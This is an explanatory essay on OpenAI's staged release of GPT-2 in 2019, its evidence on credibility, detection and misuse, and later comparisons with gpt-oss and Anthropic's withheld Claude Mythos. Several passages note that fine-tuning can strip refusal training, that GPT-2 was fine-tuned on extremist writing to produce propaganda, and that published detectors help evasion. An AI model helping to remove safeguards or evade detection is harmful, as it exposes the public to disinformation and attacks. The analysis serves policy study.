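On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two far larger language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger has about 117 billion parameters, 75 times as many as the largest GPT-2 model. OpenAI again used a permissive standard licence, this time Apache 2.0, but added a separate usage policy. People can report content that breaks OpenAI's policies through an online form. OpenAI needs these reports because, as its help page explains, it does not receive the data that people process with gpt-oss on their own computers unless they choose to share it. It is therefore hardly better able than it was in 2019 to discover who is misusing its models.

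The larger change was in what OpenAI tested before the release. It had trained the gpt-oss models to refuse harmful requests, a protection that GPT-2 never had. Attackers could undo this protection by fine-tuning, so OpenAI fine-tuned private copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biological and chemical threats and in cyberattacks. It then measured them against the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for grading dangerous abilities. An internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that even these copies did not reach that level.

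OpenAI also checked whether the gpt-oss release would give people biological capabilities that other public models lacked. On most of the tests, at least one existing model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, so OpenAI judged the release unlikely to advance the field much.

The Middlebury partners had tried harmful fine-tuning on GPT-2 by training it on extremist writing. OpenAI had said that a partner's findings might change its plans, but it had not specified what finding would stop the release. In 2025 OpenAI did set a threshold in advance, but it also judged the result against that threshold itself. The result applies to the fine-tuning methods OpenAI had in August 2025, and people who downloaded the weights can keep trying newer methods on them.

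## The evidence OpenAI gave for each further release

When OpenAI decided to release 355M in May 2019, it had no threshold of the kind it later used for gpt-oss. It had a list of considerations. In the May update to its announcement, OpenAI named these:

- how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model;
- how much people still had to do in producing the text;
- how likely others were to build and publish a similar model, and how soon;
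- signs of actual use, along with experts' inferences about uses that nobody could observe;
- demonstrations of possible misuse, such as the Amazon review generator;
- demand for the models for beneficial purposes;
- advice from experts and other interested people.

OpenAI gave no measurements for any of these and did not explain how it had weighed them. It admitted it was still uncertain about some. It concluded that 355M was riskier than 124M but much less risky than 1.5B, and that many organisations could already train something similar.

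The point about replication was the strongest. If a spammer could soon get an equivalent model elsewhere, withholding 355M would do little to stop the spammer and would deprive researchers of a useful tool. The same would be true of 774M and 1.5B once other groups had built equivalents, so the argument was about when to release the models and gave little support for withholding them permanently.

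OpenAI hoped that outsiders would use the output dataset to measure what it had not measured. It wrote that it hoped research on bias, detection and misuse would "give us the confidence to publish larger models". It did not discuss what it would do if the research gave it reason not to publish them.

### How convincing people found the text

The first figures on deception came from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University. They prompted GPT-2 with text from a New York Times story about foreign policy and divided their respondents into four groups. One group read the original story, and the other three each read a different article by GPT-2. The researchers then asked respondents whether the text was credible and whether they would share it on social media.

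In one of the GPT-2 groups, 72% found the article credible, compared with 83% for the original. *Not Your Father's Bots*, Majalla's reprint of the researchers' Foreign Affairs article, reports that a majority in each of the other groups also believed what they read. MIT Technology Review made the result sound broader when it reported that readers "on average" took GPT-2's articles for genuine news nearly as often as those from the Times. The 72% came from a single group, and people were judging whether the article was credible, not whether a human wrote it.

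A person had also chosen the samples. OpenAI explained in a footnote to its six-month post that this was meant to imitate a real disinformation operation, where someone would generate many texts and publish the best. The researchers discarded stories with obvious mistakes, such as a reference to a congressional committee that does not exist. The 72% is therefore a fair estimate of what GPT-2 could do with an editor, but not of what it would do if a spammer let it run unattended.

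In the August post announcing the release of the 774M model, OpenAI wrote that results like these made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

Kreps and McCain then compared three sizes of GPT-2. They generated text automatically with each model and asked about 500 people per model to rate the text's credibility on a ten-point scale. The 355M model scored 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the 1.5B model 6.91. In its final post, OpenAI said the small gain from 774M to 1.5B made it "more inclined" to release the largest model.

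The gain may have been even smaller than it looks. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about two points, which is only an assumption, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 500 would be

2 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.13

Chance could then explain the last step, of 0.19 points, but the step of 0.65 points from 355M to 774M would be far too large for that.

OpenAI's reasoning makes sense once 774M was public, because releasing 1.5B could then add only the harm that 774M could not do. But OpenAI itself had released 774M, and the step from 355M to 774M was larger than the step from 774M to 1.5B. The largest model gained 0.84 points over 355M. A developer that releases models in small enough steps can call each one a marginal increase, so this kind of evidence should also compare each model with a fixed starting point.

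The score also didn't measure the effort needed to get a credible article, such as how many bad ones someone had to throw away first. That effort was central to OpenAI's original fear. If 1.5B produced usable text twice as often as 774M, a spammer would benefit even if the best articles from both models were equally convincing. OpenAI had listed ease of use first among its factors in May, but it gave no figures for it in November.

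*All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) later reported three experiments and treated credibility and influence on people's foreign policy opinions as separate questions. OpenAI's two follow-up posts give figures only for credibility. Miles Brundage had also signed OpenAI's February announcement, so the published study was not wholly independent of the company.

### Detection

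Readers' difficulty in spotting GPT-2's text would matter less if software could detect it. OpenAI's simplest detector used only the words and word pairs in a text. In the release report, Solaiman and colleagues put its accuracy at 88% for text from the 124M model but only 74% for text from the 1.5B model, on a test where guessing would score 50%.

OpenAI then built a stronger detector by training RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook had published, to tell text generated by the 1.5B model from WebText. The detector was right about 95% of the time. OpenAI found that accuracy depended heavily on the sampling method, the rule for picking each next word, and that training on text from several methods made a detector more reliable.

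That was still well short of OpenAI's August estimate that a working system would need to reach 99.9% to 99.99% across many kinds of text, with very few false alarms. To see why, suppose that a website receives a million posts, that GPT-2 wrote 1% of them, and that a detector is equally accurate on human and synthetic text.

| Detector's accuracy | Synthetic posts caught, of 10,000 | Human posts wrongly flagged, of 990,000 | Share of flagged posts that are synthetic |
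|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

If a website deleted every post flagged by a detector that is 95% accurate, people would have written about five of every six deleted posts. OpenAI therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgement, public education and metadata (information about a post other than its words).

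OpenAI also gave detection as a reason to release the 1.5B model. Text from larger models was harder to classify, but detectors trained on it became more accurate. Researchers could already train a basic detector on the large supply of such text in the output dataset, but they needed the weights to study new sampling methods and fine-tuned versions. OpenAI had found that fine-tuning lowered detection accuracy further. Releasing the weights therefore helped detection research, but in fewer ways than OpenAI suggested in its final post. OpenAI also conceded that publishing the detector would help people evade it.

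### The search for misuse

By November OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It summarised this as "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda.

OpenAI's monitoring relied heavily on public online forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged in the release report that state-backed groups, which had the most resources for a disinformation campaign, were harder to observe, even with expert help. OpenAI also had no record of what people generated with the weights they downloaded.

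OpenAI's work on detection makes the lack of evidence of misuse less reassuring. If readers found the text credible and the best detector raised too many false alarms to use alone, a competent campaign could have gone unnoticed. OpenAI was more likely to notice amateurs who boasted about their plans, and it admitted in the final post that it could not be aware of every threat. The lack of evidence does suggest that there was no sudden surge of openly discussed abuse, which was one reasonable fear in February.

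### Two attempts to copy the model

By August, while OpenAI was gathering this evidence, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Some developers followed OpenAI's example and limited their releases. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington held back the largest versions of their model Grover, and AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own model because that matched what others had made public. This suggests that OpenAI influenced what other laboratories considered acceptable to release, so each larger GPT-2 model may have made it easier for them to publish larger models too.

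Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in about a week, on hardware he described as more powerful than OpenAI's. He had intended to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to people who disagreed. He reported in his *Addendum* that the model was much weaker than he had thought. He had made mistakes in his evaluation, including letting test data mix with training data, and OpenAI helped him find the correct scores.

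Those scores were perplexities, which measure a model's uncertainty about the next word. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely words. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, OpenAI's model scored 8.63 and Leahy's scored 109.47. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as 124M, but he still withheld it, partly because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better one and partly because releasing it would have undermined his argument for caution.

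Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling, replicated GPT-2 within days of the release of 774M in August. They adapted Grover's training code, collected their own version of WebText and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on computing time that Google had donated. They valued that time at about $50,000, the same as Howard's first estimate in February. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues reported perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most datasets, and they published the weights.

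Leahy's failure shows that money and hardware were not enough in June. That changed quickly once another laboratory had published working training code, as Gokaslan and Cohen's success shows. OpenAI had said in its August post that nobody had yet publicly released a model of this size, which was no longer true after Gokaslan and Cohen released theirs.

Gokaslan and Cohen argued that publishing their model would help people defend against abuse, because large language models were the best tools for recognising text written by similar models. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on defences more than it slowed replication. OpenAI's experience with detectors partly supports Cohen, although the output dataset had already made withholding the model less of an obstacle for researchers.

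For about the last ten weeks before 5 November, OpenAI withheld its model even though anyone could download a close substitute, so the delay could no longer do much to keep such a model from spammers. OpenAI said it continued because it wanted to complete a test case, and that reason fits these weeks better than fear of misuse does.

### What could have stopped the releases

OpenAI never specified how much misuse, or which finding by a partner, would be enough to change its plan, so its evidence could support either releasing the next model or withholding it. For example, OpenAI treated the credibility of GPT-2's articles as a reason for caution but still released the next model. It also treated the weakness of detectors as a danger, and then as a reason to give researchers the weights.

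The lack of observed misuse has at least three explanations. GPT-2 may never have been much use to criminals. The delay may have worked by giving websites and researchers time to prepare before the better models came out. Or people may have misused GPT-2 without OpenAI noticing. These explanations support different policies for the next model, but OpenAI could not tell them apart with the evidence it had. It would have needed to predict how much abuse would follow each release, then check using a method that could detect it.

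OpenAI had an answer to this criticism. Since May it had said that staged release was meant to allow time for study. On that view, the policy could succeed without proving that GPT-2 was dangerous or safe. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the AI community would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed.

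The Cornell and Middlebury studies were possible because OpenAI shared the models before releasing them. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which OpenAI belonged to, called the staged release "a useful experiment" that had uncovered subtle problems in deciding how to publish risky research. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had achieved little for GPT-2, because the work was so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent.

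This is a good defence of a delay, but it does not explain why it should have lasted nine months. If the aim was to allow time for study, OpenAI could have fixed the dates in advance or waited for particular studies to finish. In August it had said that research from all four partners would inform its decision, but in its final post it reported findings from only Cornell and Middlebury.

### How people judge the precedent now

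Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's release report, later moved to Hugging Face. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places GPT-2 in a longer history and describes a range from fully closed to fully open systems, with staged release near the closed end. She defines staged release as release over a "predetermined" period. GPT-2 fits this definition only loosely because OpenAI never published a timetable. She gives Stable Diffusion as an example of how such a plan can fail. The weights of this image generator leaked 12 days after its developer first let people use it online.

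Solaiman also found that restricted access to language models had become more common since GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies. This does not show that GPT-2 caused the change, because companies also had commercial reasons to keep valuable models private. They could sell access over the internet without releasing the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI described its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and attributed it to an old belief that artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, would arrive in a sudden leap. By then it expected gradual progress and preferred "iterative deployment", or learning from each system it releases.

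Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, rejected this account. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quoted him as saying that OpenAI had released GPT-2 "incrementally, with lessons shared at each step", and that none of its caution depended on expecting a sudden leap. He worried that, under the new account, a company would keep releasing models unless it had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

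The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI published its reasoning with each further release, and the dangers it named, such as spam and fake news, had nothing to do with a sudden leap. Clark's remark about historical examples shows that OpenAI was partly practising for more advanced AI, but it could do that without expecting such AI to arrive suddenly. Brundage exaggerated when he called the launch "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI at first refused to release the model and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

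Comparisons with GPT-2 became common again in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, had since helped found Anthropic. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* described Mythos as the first system since GPT-2 that a major developer had judged too dangerous for the public. Anthropic gave selected companies access so they could find and repair flaws in their software, an arrangement much like OpenAI's partnerships.

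Anthropic had much stronger evidence about Claude Mythos than OpenAI had about GPT-2 in February 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model produced two in several hundred attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had early access and found that Mythos completed expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time. But the institute's tests had very weak defences, and security specialists disagreed about how much the model would change in practice.

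Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, later in 2026. The article *Behold Mythos!* describes safeguards that make the model refuse certain requests, including some about biology and cybersecurity, or pass them to a less capable model. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus saw the release as a repeat of 2019, arguing that Anthropic had won attention by calling a model too dangerous and then sold it with some guardrails added. But the safeguards are an important difference from GPT-2. OpenAI added none to the 1.5B model, and anyone with the weights could have removed any it had added.

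The debate has since shifted to models that laboratories have not released at all. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (November 2026) relayed an Axios report that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Axios based its report on more than two dozen sources.
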